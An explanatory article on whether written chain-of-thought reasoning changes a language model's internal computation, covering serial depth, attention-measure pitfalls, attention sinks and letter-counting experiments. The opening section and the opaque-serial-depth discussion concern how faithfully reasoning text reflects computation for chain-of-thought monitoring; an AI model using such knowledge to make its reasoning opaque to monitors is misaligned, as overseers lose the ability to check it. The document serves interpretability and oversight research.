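# Whether chain-of-thought reasoning changes internal processing in language models, and how to measure it

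## What it would mean for written reasoning to change a model's internal state

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer, including intermediate results, plans, corrections, and remarks such as "let me check". Users first got models to write this text by adding a phrase like "let's think step by step" or a few worked examples to the prompt. Many newer models have a thinking mode that special tokens in the prompt switch on or off. When it is on, the model writes a chain of thought before it answers.

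Writing out reasoning steps often helps a model. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), Sprague and colleagues found large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic across 20 benchmarks, with small or even negative effects elsewhere. Whether the steps change anything inside the model, beyond adding more text, is a separate question. It matters because developers read chains of thought to monitor their models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which one AI agent reviews another's actions and reasoning text. This monitoring depends on how well the text reflects the computation behind it, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor in this way.

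### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at position i in the text after layer ℓ is called a hidden state, written h(i, ℓ).

Inside a layer, attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from each hidden state. It compares the query at the current position only with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and converts the matches into attention weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. The head then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. After the heads, a feed-forward network processes each position separately, and the layer adds the outputs of the heads and the network to the vector it received. *Towards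 Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a head can copy the content of the one earlier position that meets some condition, or average over several positions, and that the feed-forward network can multiply, select, or look something up in a table.

At the top of the stack the model converts the hidden state at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software samples one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write this as one function f, from a text to its next token, which the software applies over and over:

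f⁰(x) = x, and fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)),

where x is the question and the dot means "append". The function is the same at every step. Only its input grows.

The weights, the text so far and a cache of earlier computations persist from one token to the next. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed while the model writes, and the text grows by one token each time. The cache holds the keys and values that each layer computed at every earlier position, so that later positions can attend to them without recomputing them. It saves time but adds no information beyond the text and weights. Earlier positions never depend on later ones, so the software could delete the cache and rebuild it from the text, up to rounding error. A model with the same weights and the same tokens therefore has the same hidden states, no matter who wrote the tokens. Researchers rely on this in replay, where they feed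 a model a fixed text instead of letting it write its own, so that the text is the same across conditions.

The hidden state h(i, ℓ) depends only on the hidden states of layer ℓ−1 at position i and earlier. Something the model works out at layer 20 can therefore directly influence later positions only at layer 21 and above. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) illustrates this with diagrams in which information inside the network can travel up or to the right, but not down. Information can return to the bottom layer only through the sampled token. One choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, whereas a hidden state consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

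### Why an intermediate result adds serial steps

To answer (17 + 26) × 3 at once, a model has to compute 43 and then triple it in later layers. Suppose it has 36 layers and the 43 first appears at layer 30. Only six layers are left for the multiplication, and the layers below 30, which may well include the ones that multiply well, can't use the 43. If the model instead writes "17 + 26 = 43", the token for 43 enters at the first layer of the next position, so all 36 layers are available for the multiplication.

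Real models do run out of layers like this. Biran and colleagues, whose experiments Pan and colleagues describe, studied factual questions that require two look-ups, with the second depending on the result of the first. Many wrong answers arose because the first look-up finished in too late a layer. The experimenters could correct such errors by inserting the late hidden state at an earlier layer, which the architecture does not normally allow.

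If a model has L layers and writes T tokens before its answer, the longest path from question to answer runs through L × (T + 1) layers, because each token requires a full pass and can depend on the token before it. For a 36-layer model that writes 20 tokens first, the path is 756 layers long, compared with 36 for a direct answer. A longer question does not lengthen this path. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, describe extra input as making the computation wider but not deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantify this difference for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, by counting elementary operations on one or two numbers at a time. For the 1B model, their upper bound on the steps between one token and the next is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ N, where N is the total length of the text. Doubling the length of the text adds 8 steps to this bound, while writing one more token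 allows another pass, for which the bound is over 4,000 steps.

Complexity theory can describe how much written reasoning extends what a transformer can compute. Feng and colleagues studied arithmetic expressions, evaluated modulo a prime to keep the numbers small. They proved that for a transformer with any fixed number of layers, even if its width grows polynomially with the length of the expression, there is some length at which it cannot directly give the correct value of every expression. The proof assumes realistic numerical precision and the widely believed conjecture that constant-depth circuits cannot do everything that logarithmic-depth circuits can (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹). Yet a transformer with five layers, five attention heads per layer and a fixed width can solve expressions of any length by writing out the steps. In experiments with small transformers on arithmetic and three other tasks,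 models trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, while models trained on worked solutions learned to solve the tasks.

Merrill and Sabharwal studied how the number of written steps affects what a transformer can compute. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The last two results assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to how the layers normalise their inputs.

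These theorems concern growing inputs, and they show only what some choice of weights could compute, which may not be what a trained model does. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, a paper on transformers whose depth grows slowly with the input, points out that ordinary models can do multi-step reasoning when the context is short. A large model may well solve a problem as short as (17 + 26) × 3 in a single pass, in which case it might not use the written "43" at all.

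He and colleagues have a result that also applies to trained models, however they were trained. Replacing the chain with something that does not depend on the chain's content, such as a row of dots or a repeat of the question, limits accuracy to at most the best that any constant-depth circuit achieves on the task. The architecture therefore implies that a model that succeeds at a sufficiently serial task needs the content of its chain, though that content need not be readable to a human. The result also counts against the claim, in the survey by Pan and colleagues, that generating extra tokens provides computational depth whatever the tokens mean. A predetermined dot carries no information from the model's top layer back to its bottom layer, so it gives the model another position to compute at, which can be useful, but no additional depth.

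This argument assumes that the results of later layers can reach earlier layers only through the token, a bottleneck that some experimental designs remove. COCONUT, for example, feeds the final hidden state directly back in as the next input. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) gives rules for deciding which architectures still have this bottleneck. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who said that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Outsiders have only the company's word for this, but if it is true, the argument applies to those models largely unchanged.

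### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Pan and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought puts a model into a "reasoning mode". Part of their evidence is a type of attention head that Cabannes and colleagues found, which attends to the words "Step 4" when the model is about to write "Step 5". Such a head clearly retrieves earlier text. It might do exactly the same with a numbered list in a cookbook, though, and then "mode" would be the wrong word. At least four different claims go under the heading of reasoning changing a model's internal processing:

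1. *Context change*: written steps alter later activations because they add text to attend to.
2. *Use of the text*: the answer causally depends on what the written steps say.
3. *Mode change*: with the text held fixed, the model processes it differently when it is reasoning.
4. *Self-monitoring state*: an internal variable about the model's own processing, such as confidence, causes its self-checking text and its later steps.

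Written reasoning always changes a model's internal state in one sense, because it adds text to the context. If "17 + 26 = 43" is added, attention heads at later positions must divide weights that sum to 1 among more positions. The hidden state that produces the answer will therefore differ from that of a direct answer, as it would if the added text were about the weather. An experiment that only finds different activations with and without a chain of thought confirms what was already certain. Measures of how widely a head spreads its attention are especially prone to this problem because they change with text length alone.

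Each of the remaining claims could be false even if the others are true. A model could depend on every digit it writes and still process its own chain as it would a page from a textbook. To test these claims, researchers have to look inside the model or interfere with it. A probe is a small classifier that they train to read a piece of information, such as the 43, from hidden states. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. Head ablation switches off chosen attention heads to see what the model can no longer do. Activation patching copies hidden states from one run into another to test what they cause. For instance, researchers might copy them from a run on (17 + 27) × 3 into a run on the original problem. Steering adds a chosen vector to the hidden states to push the model's behaviour in one direction.

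Replaying a model's own chain with one digit altered is enough to test whether its answer depends on the text. If the problem is 3 × (17 + 26) and the chain is changed to read "17 + 26 = 44", an answer of 132 shows that the model used the altered sum. The correct answer, 129, is evidence against dependence, especially if the model also gives 129 when the chain is removed or replaced with dots. An answer of 132 doesn't show that the model needs the text, because it might have reached 129 without any. A model that answers 129 may have ignored the chain, or it may have processed the chain and corrected the error.

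A **mode change** is harder to test because the same weights and tokens always produce the same hidden states, which is also what makes replay possible. A single model can therefore only be in a different mode if some earlier token put it there, and the obvious candidates are the tokens that switch thinking mode on and off. The test is to replay "17 + 26 = 43, and 43 × 3 =" after each setting of the switch and compare the hidden states at these identical tokens. They will differ a little in any case because the model also attends to the switch's own text, which is a context change. A mode change should produce a clearly larger difference than an irrelevant edit of the same length does, and patching the hidden states from the thinking run into the direct run should alter how the model goes on to handle the 43. It would count against a mode change if the difference were no larger than the irrelevant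 edit's, if patching did nothing, or if the same heads carried the 43 forward under both settings and ablating them did the same damage.

Suppose a model writes "17 + 26 = 43. Let me check." It may have been unsure of the answer, or it may have learned to write "let me check" after a result because its training text often did. The question is whether the model is engaging in metacognition, which means monitoring and regulating its own processing. This definition is functional. It requires an internal variable that tracks how the processing is going and affects what happens next, and it makes no claim about experience.

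Both halves of the definition need evidence. For monitoring, a probe should find a variable that predicts whether the model's own result is right, and predicts it better than a reader could from the question and the text so far. Otherwise the variable may only reflect that the problem looks hard. For regulation, steering that variable towards "unsure" should make the model write "let me check" more often and then actually redo the addition, and steering it the other way should make checks rarer. The claim would be weakened if the model wrote the phrase as often after 43 as after 44. It would also be weakened if steering added or removed the phrase without changing the arithmetic that followed, since the variable would then control only the wording.

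## Attention measures and how text length distorts them

Many studies of reasoning start from attention weights because they are easy to record and each one links two positions in the text. Researchers often measure these weights at the answer query, the position from which the model produces its final answer, and compare runs with and without a chain of thought. These runs differ in text length, and every common summary of attention weights can change with length alone.

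### Four common measures

Suppose a head can attend to n positions, including its own, and gives them the weights a₁, …, aₙ, which sum to 1. Attention entropy measures how widely the head spreads these weights:

H = −Σ aᵢ ln aᵢ

H is 0 if one position gets all the weight. It reaches its maximum, ln n, if every position gets 1/n. Because this maximum grows with the text, some researchers divide by it. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, a study of how models count letters, use this normalised version, which runs from 0 to 1:

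H_norm = H / ln n

Entropy is easier to picture when converted to an effective number of positions, exp(H). This is how many positions an evenly spread head would attend to if it had the same entropy. A head with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has H = 0.94, or about 2.6 effective positions.

The fourth measure is the share of attention on a source, such as the question or the written reasoning. It is the sum of the weights on all the tokens of that source.

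### The same head at 50 and 500 tokens

An attention head computes a score sᵢ for how well its query matches the key at each position i, then converts the scores into weights aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ). The sum runs over all n positions, so each added token lowers the weights of the others even if their scores stay the same.

The table follows three imaginary heads as the text grows from 50 to 500 tokens. Each one keeps to a single rule throughout.

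| Rule | H | H / ln n | exp(H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even weight on the same 10 positions | 2.30 → 2.30 | 0.59 → 0.37 | 10 → 10 |
| Even weight on every position | 3.91 → 6.21 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 50 → 500 |
| One position scores 5 above all the others | 1.53 → 5.33 | 0.39 → 0.86 | 4.6 → 206 |

As the text gets longer, normalised entropy falls for one head, stays the same for another and more than doubles for the last, although each head still follows the same rule. Raw entropy is the right measure for a head that attends to only ten positions, and normalised entropy for one that spreads its attention evenly. A researcher would therefore have to know which rule a head follows before choosing a measure.

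Attention shares have the same problem. Suppose the first 50 tokens are the question and the other 450 are reasoning. Before the reasoning, the question necessarily gets 100% of the attention. Afterwards it gets 10% from the head that spreads its attention evenly, and 30% from the head with one high-scoring position, if that position is in the question. These drops are only a context change, even though a researcher could truthfully report that attention had moved from the question to the reasoning.

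Real heads can't fully avoid this dilution. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof by Veličković and colleagues that attention over the whole text cannot stay sharp as the text gets longer. A finite vocabulary limits how far one score can rise above the rest, so enough low-scoring tokens will together outweigh a high-scoring one.

In one experiment by Xue and colleagues, models played ten letter-counting games in a single conversation, without thinking. Normalised entropy at the answer query fell from 0.630 in the first three games to 0.607 in the last three. Xue and colleagues interpret this as more concentrated attention, but acknowledge that the conversation also grew. For a head with constant H, growth from 1,000 to about 1,300 tokens would produce the whole fall. The real conversation probably grew by much more, since the early games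 had an average of one game before them and the late games had eight. If it grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, for example, the effective number of positions for a head with these average values would have risen from 78 to 154, meaning its attention became less concentrated in absolute terms.

The share of attention on the current game's letters also fell, from 4.5% to 3.8%. With the same assumed lengths, diluting attention evenly across the longer text would have cut this share to about 1.1%, so it fell far less than expected from length alone.

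A simple check is to compare a source's share of the attention with its share of the tokens. If a question makes up 10% of the text and gets 30% of the attention, it gets three times what it would if attention were spread evenly. This ratio can show disproportionate attention within one text, but it is a poor way to compare texts of different lengths, because its maximum rises from 1 when the question is the whole text to 10 when the question is a tenth of it. Replay avoids the problem by keeping the length the same.

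### Attention on the first token

Many attention heads put much of their weight on the first token of the text, almost regardless of what that token is. Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They ran Meta's Llama-2-7B on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Above the bottom two layers, the last token often put more than half of its attention on the first token.

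Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted the heads that give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention weight on average. In Llama-2-7B, 92% of heads did so on ordinary text and 90% on random tokens, so the pattern can hardly depend on what the text means. Even this count tends to fall as texts get longer, so the researchers fixed the length when comparing models.

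According to Barbero and colleagues, an attention sink lets a head do almost nothing. The weights must sum to 1, so the head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is a good match. The first token has a very short value vector, so a head that gives it nearly all the weight adds little to the hidden state. In Google's Gemma 7B, one head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker that opens the text.

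They argue that this keeps deep models from blending all positions together. Changing one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", disturbed Gemma 7B's hidden states much more when the prompt lacked its opening marker. Sinks were also more common in larger models. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads in the 8B model gave the first token more than 0.8 of their attention weight on average, compared with 78% in the 405B model.

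A sink can inflate the measured attention on a question, because the first token usually belongs to the question or comes just before it. If a head gives 0.6 of its weight to the first token and spreads the rest evenly over the other 499 positions, a 50-token question that includes the first token gets 64% of the head's attention. Dropping the first token and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 lowers the question's share to 10%, which is what an even spread predicts. The sink also makes entropy misleading, because it gives an effective number of 24 positions even though the head spreads its remaining weight evenly over 499.

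Removing the first token is not always enough. *House of Cards* (2024), a study of unusually large weights in language models, found that the first full stop is also a sink in Llama-2-7B. It found no sinks in the early layers of Gemma-2, which attended mainly to nearby tokens. Researchers therefore have to check where the sinks are in each model before computing attention shares.

### Averages over many heads

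Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and averaging over all of them can hide large changes in individual heads. If ten heads raised their attention on the question from 10% to 90%, the average would rise by only about 0.8 percentage points. If ten others also did the reverse, the average wouldn't change.

For entropy, the order of the calculation also matters. If ten heads each put all their weight on a different position, each has an entropy of 0, so their mean entropy is 0. Averaging the weights first and then computing the entropy gives 2.30, the same as for one head that spreads its attention evenly over ten positions.

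Xue and colleagues compute the entropy of each head before averaging, and in most of their attention analyses they use only heads that attend strongly to the letters. They rank the heads on half of the conversations, keep the smallest set that accounts for at least 90% of the attention to the letters, and measure those heads on the other half. Without this split, some heads would appear selective only because of chance variation in the data used to pick them.

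Other researchers rate each head by a retrieval score, which measures how reliably it attends to the item the model needs. If they test 1,024 heads separately at the usual 5% threshold, about 51 would appear to differ between conditions by chance, so researchers have to correct for the number of tests.

### Whether attention weights show influence

Even a carefully measured attention weight may be weak evidence of what determined the answer. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this in *Attention is not Explanation*, using recurrent networks (an older type of model that reads text in sequence) with one attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

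Neither expectation held consistently. The researchers ranked words by attention and by gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, averaged 0.37 on film reviews and only about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. Ranking words by the effect of deleting each one gave similarly weak agreement with attention.

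They also searched for alternative weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. For one negative review, the trained network had put much of its weight on the word "waste". The alternative put it on "was" instead, and the network still rated the review negative with the same confidence.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence from the correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had found new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained network would produce them. And if two sets of weights lead to the same prediction, either can still be one explanation of it.

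Their own experiments partly supported using attention as an explanation. On two news tasks, networks with fixed, even weights did about as well as networks with learned attention, so these tasks could not show whether attention explains anything. On the other tasks, they gave the learned weights to a much simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours. When identifying diabetes from hospital notes, this network scored 0.75 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy (F1) with the learned weights and 0.40 with even ones. It scored 0.50 with weights from a network trained to attend differently while making similar predictions. For anaemia, however, these alternative weights worked just as well as the originals.

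Given this dispute, attention weights are imperfect evidence of which parts of the input matter to a model. Serrano and Smith (2019) altered the attention weights of trained text classifiers and concluded in *Is Attention Interpretable?* that attention "noisily predicts" how important a part of the input is.

Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks, as did Wiegreffe and Pinter, so their numbers do not apply to transformers. Attention weights in transformers also call for caution, because by the middle layers the hidden state at each position already contains information from earlier positions. A head that attends to the final full stop of a question may be retrieving a summary of the whole question.

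The length of the value vector matters as well. A weight of 0.8 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08, while a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, reports that Kobayashi and colleagues proposed a correction that accounts for these lengths. The correction gives a better estimate of what a head adds at one layer, but later layers may not use that contribution or may cancel it. Testing whether the contribution affects the answer requires an intervention, such as ablating the head or altering a reasoning step.

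### An informal experiment on Llama-2-7B

An experiment that its author posted on an online forum shows how these problems can add up. It is only an illustration, since it used one old model and nine prompts. In one prompt, a coin is in a jar, the jar is in a crate and the crate is in a garage, and the model has to name the room the coin is in.

The author reported that while the model wrote its explanation, about 85% of attention went to the question and less than 10% to the explanation itself. The model strongly favoured the right answer from the first written token. Reordering the premises had almost no effect on the model's internal score for that answer. The author concluded that chain of thought in this model is retrieval of associated words, not reasoning.

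The 85% figure is reported without a baseline. The coin question is roughly 40 tokens, including the opening marker. Once the model has written seven tokens, the question makes up 85% of the text, so even attention would produce the reported figure. After 20 written tokens, the question still makes up 67% of the text. At that length, if a head puts 0.6 of its weight on the first token and spreads the rest evenly, the question receives 86% of the attention. Both known attention sinks in Llama-2-7B, the first token and the first full stop, are in the prompt.

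The post also describes a case that doesn't fit its conclusion well. Attention on the prompt was above 80% for the first 13 written tokens, then fell to about 40% by the seventeenth, about the same as attention on nearby text. Four extra tokens can't account for such a drop, so something other than length changed. Some heads may have started attending to recent text.

The early answer is unsurprising for questions this easy. "Garage" is the only room in the coin problem, so the model can answer without following the coin from container to container. A commenter on the post similarly suggested that the model may not need its written reasoning for such questions. Even if it doesn't, we can't infer from this how it handles problems it can't solve in one pass.

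The argument from reordering is the weakest. A model that reasons perfectly should give the same answer when the premises are reordered, because their order doesn't affect the conclusion. In the coin example, the coin is in the garage either way. The author expected reordering to disturb a model that reasons because logic proceeds in order, but that applies to the steps of a deduction and not to its premises.

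Sensitivity to order is a known weakness of language models. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) gave models logic puzzles with the same rules in different orders. On puzzles that needed 12 rules, GPT-4-turbo produced a valid proof 96.5% of the time when the rules followed the order of the proof, and between 76% and 84.5% of the time in other orders. GPT-3.5-turbo, a weaker model, fell from 30% to 2% or less. Models often invented facts when the next rule on the list did not yet apply. These models are old, and newer ones may cope better. By the forum author's criterion, the failures would count as signs of reasoning.

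The reordering result also doesn't clearly show that reordering has no effect. The author copied activations from the run with reordered premises into the original run, and divided the resulting change in the answer's score by the original score. Probabilities depend only on the differences between tokens' scores, so adding 100 to every score would make the reported effect much smaller without changing the model's behaviour.

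The answer's score rose slightly on six of the nine prompts and fell on the three that required arithmetic. For "C is A plus B", it fell from 8.88 to 8.32, which would reduce the odds of the answer by about 43% if the other scores stayed the same. Three prompts are too few to show that arithmetic depends on order, but these results don't support a claim of no effect either.

A model that only associates words would also be unaffected by the order of the premises, so this test can't distinguish it from one that reasons. A better test would keep the same words but change the correct answer. Suppose the coin is in the jar, the key is in the crate, the jar is in the attic and the crate is in the garage. Swapping "coin" and "key" changes the correct answer to "Where is the coin?" from the attic to the garage. A model that treats the prompt as an unordered collection of words would give the same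 answer both times. Copying activations between these two prompts would also be more informative, because any information they contain about the coin's location should shift the answer towards the other room.

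## Counting letters with and without thinking

Xue and colleagues compared direct answers with answers after thinking on a task where it is clear how much each part of the input should matter. Letters arrive one at a time in a conversation, and the model has to decide which of two target letters has appeared more often. It can get every answer right by counting both targets.

### One history, two ways of answering

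A system prompt lists the target letters, for example E and H, and instructs the model to count how often each appears. Each later message shows one letter and its step number. The model can reply WAIT or name a letter. In the main experiment, the researchers wrote WAIT into the conversation at every turn except the last, so the model always saw the whole sequence.

The baseline condition has 40 letters and a coherence of 0.10. Coherence is the difference between the two counts divided by their total, so one letter appears 22 times and the other 18. Six other conditions each change only the coherence (to 0.05, 0.15 or 0.20), the length (to 20 or 60 letters), or the share of distractors, which are other letters that the model should ignore. Each condition has 200 sequences, and every model received the same ones.

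Each trial splits into two branches at the last letter. The model answers immediately in one branch and writes up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning first in the other. The branches differ only in whether thinking is switched on. They share the same messages and earlier replies, and no instruction asks for or discourages reasoning.

If the switch's tokens come after the letters, anything the model computed while reading the letters is available in both branches, because the same weights and tokens produce the same hidden states. If a model's template puts the switch in the system prompt, it could affect how the model processes every letter. Either way, the branches differ in both the switch and the reasoning text, so comparing them can't separate a mode change from a context change.

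The researchers tested seven models. They ran four locally (Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B from Alibaba, and Gemma-4-E2B and Gemma-4-E4B from Google) and recorded attention in five layers of each. They used the other three (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Inkling-Small and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning) through an online service that returned scores for only the 20 most likely tokens, and recorded no attention data for them.

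The Qwen models used different sampling settings in the two modes. The two Qwen3.5 models, for example, had a temperature of 0.7 for direct answers and 1.0 for thinking (a higher temperature makes the text more varied). During thinking, they also had a penalty on tokens they had already used. These settings could affect the main measures only through the reasoning text, because those measures use the model's scores for the two letters before any sampling. The penalty might make it harder to write out a list of Es and Hs, in which case the experiment would understate the benefit of thinking.

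### The integration kernel

Accuracy alone doesn't show which letters influenced an answer, so Xue and colleagues estimated an integration kernel. For each position in the sequence, the kernel gives the amount by which a letter there shifts the final answer. Psychologists use integration kernels to study how people and animals weigh evidence that arrives over time.

Let xᵢ be +1 if the letter at position i is E, −1 if it is H, and 0 if it is a distractor. Let y be the model's final score for E minus its final score for H. The researchers fitted a regression across the trials of each condition, with a slight penalty on large weights:

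y ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀x₄₀

The constant b absorbs any general preference for one of the answers, and the weights w₁ to w₄₀ are the kernel. The correct answer depends on the number of Es minus the number of Hs, which is x₁ + x₂ + … + x₄₀. Every letter counts equally in this sum, so a model that compares the counts correctly should have a flat kernel. Larger weights near the end indicate a recency effect.

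Most people don't weight evidence evenly either. In *A divisive model of evidence accumulation explains uneven weighting of evidence*, Keung, Hagen and Wilson (2020) played 133 people trains of 20 clicks, with each click in the left or right ear, and asked which side had more. Of the participants, 12% weighted the clicks evenly, 53% gave most weight to the middle, 31% to the beginning and 4% to the end. The uneven weighting accounted for about 27% of all errors.

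Given these results, one of Xue and colleagues' conclusions looks too strong. They say that humans and animals, unlike language models, turn such elementary computations into automatic processes. Keung and colleagues mention earlier work that found flat kernels in rats and highly trained people, but ordinary participants mostly lacked them. Xue and colleagues did not test people on the letter task.

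### Even weights, uneven attention

Direct answers were close to guessing, and the models assigned less probability to the correct letter as the task became harder. The average kernel showed a recency effect in all seven conditions. This is consistent with near-guessing, because the last few letters are a poor guide to the whole sequence. In the baseline condition, a model would be right 55% of the time if it just named the last letter, and about 60% of the time if it named the majority among the last five.

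None of the seven models uses more than 12 billion parameters to process a token, so much larger models may do better without thinking.

After thinking, performance improved and the weights became nearly uniform. This flat kernel adds limited information beyond the improved performance, because any reliable way of getting the right answer would produce one. In the baseline condition the counts always differ by four, so x₁ + … + x₄₀ is always 4 or −4. If a model is always right and always has the same gap, c, between its two scores, then y equals c/4 times that sum, and the regression gives every position a weight of almost exactly c/4. The kernel is more informative about direct answers, because it shows which letters had too little influence.

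Xue and colleagues also measured how the answer query divided its attention among the original letters, using the heads that attended to the letters most. Although thinking had evened out the letters' influence, attention was still concentrated on the first and last letters, as it was without thinking. The attention pattern was the same for 20, 40 and 60 letters.

Both can be true because the kernel reflects the whole computation, including every token of reasoning, while attention at the answer query reflects only the last step. Suppose the model has written "E: 22, H: 18". Let D be the difference between the written counts, and let the final score depend strongly on D and weakly on the letters themselves:

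y = βD + d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + … + d₄₀x₄₀

If the written counts are correct, D equals x₁ + … + x₄₀, so the total weight of the letter at position i is β + dᵢ. If β = 2 and dᵢ is 0.1 for the first and last letters and 0 for the rest, the kernel ranges only from 2.0 to 2.1, so it looks flat even though all of the direct influence comes from those two letters.

The attention profile also doesn't show how much attention the letters received in total, because the researchers scaled it to sum to 1 across the letters. It could look the same whether the letters received 50% of the answer query's attention or 1%. In the examples the researchers examined closely, the answer query attended to a written summary of the counts.

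Attention and influence didn't match well for direct answers either. Attention was high at both ends of the sequence, but the kernel was skewed towards the last letters. This may be because later tokens, such as the inserted WAITs, can carry information about earlier letters. The attention profile covers only the letters, so it would not show a running count stored at those tokens.

### Building a count or reading one out

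Thinking could have improved the answers in two ways. On the construction hypothesis, the model has no accurate count when the letters end and builds one in the text as it thinks. On the readout hypothesis, the model has already formed a count in its hidden states but fails to use it when answering directly, and thinking gives the model better access to it. Either would produce better answers and a flat kernel.

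Xue and colleagues favour construction, mainly because of what the models wrote. In the example trials, the models went back through the letters in order, wrote down intermediate counts and sometimes checked them before answering. The researchers chose these trials as illustrations and report that most others they inspected looked similar, but they did not measure how often this happened. The system prompt also tells the model to count, so it may write out a count whether or not it already has one.

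The length of the reasoning also suggests that the model recounts the letters, since it grew with the number of letters far more than it varied with coherence. Recounting 60 letters should take about three times as many tokens as recounting 20, whereas reading out a finished count should take about the same number for either. But again, a model that recounts because of instructions in the prompt would show the same pattern.

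The recency effect also supports the construction explanation. If a model formed an accurate count and a later layer garbled it, the damage should not depend on each letter's position, so the kernel would be low but flat. The actual kernels were skewed, so direct answers must have relied at least partly on something other than an even count, though the model could still have had an even count that it didn't use. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the bias could arise when the model takes in the letters, retains them or produces the answer. They did not probe the hidden states for a running count, so they do not rule out readout.

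Other researchers have found counts inside models that gave wrong answers. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) describes an experiment in which five small models had to say how many times "apple" appeared in a list of ten. Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8. Yet a probe could recover the number of repeated words almost perfectly from every layer after the initial embedding, including the layer where 8 became the leading answer. The feed-forward network in that layer produced the 8, and ablating it changed the output. However, a list of repeated words gets longer with every item, so the probe may have detected the length of the text rather than a count.

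*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by asking models how many times a letter occurs in a word, such as the number of p's in "apple". Their accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing among 1, 2 and 3. Early and middle layers still contained information about the correct count, but a few components in the last layers suppressed it.

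Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) also studied Gemma-4-E4B, one of the models that Xue and colleagues used. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, they could read a noisy running count from the model's hidden states when it had to count records scattered through a long text without thinking.

These findings make readout more plausible, but none of the tasks required a model to track the difference between two counts over 40 turns. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) argue that models count across their layers, so limited depth makes larger counts less precise. On this view, a model could have a running count too imprecise to distinguish 22 from 18.

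*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) gives more direct evidence about what thinking does. In one experiment, Google's Gemma-4-26B read a history of swaps between four objects and was asked where they ended up. The researchers replaced the hidden states at the last swap with those from a different history, but left the text unchanged. Without thinking, the model's answers moved towards the other history in 28 to 59% of questions, compared with 13 to 39% after a control edit. With thinking on, the model went back over the written history and undid the effect of the replacement in 38 of 39 cases.

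If the model had read out the stored state while thinking, the replacement should have affected those answers too. Instead, the model rebuilt the state from the text. This supports the construction hypothesis, though only for one model and a task without counting. It also shows that the two hypotheses don't cover every case, because the model had a stored state that its direct answers depended on, yet it still built a new one while thinking.

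Dai and Fan also tested how far models could count identical items, such as a row of the letter "a" separated by commas. Every model whose limit they could determine eventually lost count, at a median of 50 items and at most 627. They compared 77 models with thinking on and off. The median change in this limit was zero, even though thinking used a median of 224 times as many tokens. They argue that a written note such as "20 so far" helps little if nothing distinguishes the twentieth item from the twenty-first. In the letter task, each letter has a step number, so a model that recounts can keep its place.

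This contrast fits construction, because thinking helped mostly when the model could recount from the text. But readout could also explain it. In the six open models probed, the hidden states no longer contained an exact count once the list was longer than the model's limit, so there may have been no exact count to read out.

Xue and colleagues suggest probing the hidden states at every turn and altering the written counts to decide between the hypotheses.

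### Ten games in one conversation

Xue and colleagues used their ten-game conversations to test whether models get better at answering directly with practice. Each game had 20 letters, and the two counts differed by only two. The models decided when to stop waiting and answer, and the only feedback after each game was whether they had been right.

The models got worse as the games went on, giving less probability to the correct letter. Their choices also became more concentrated on one option, so in this limited sense they became more confident. The recency effect was stronger in the last three games than in the first three, and only the final letter's weight clearly changed. The kernels exclude the roughly 12% of games in which the model answered before seeing every letter.

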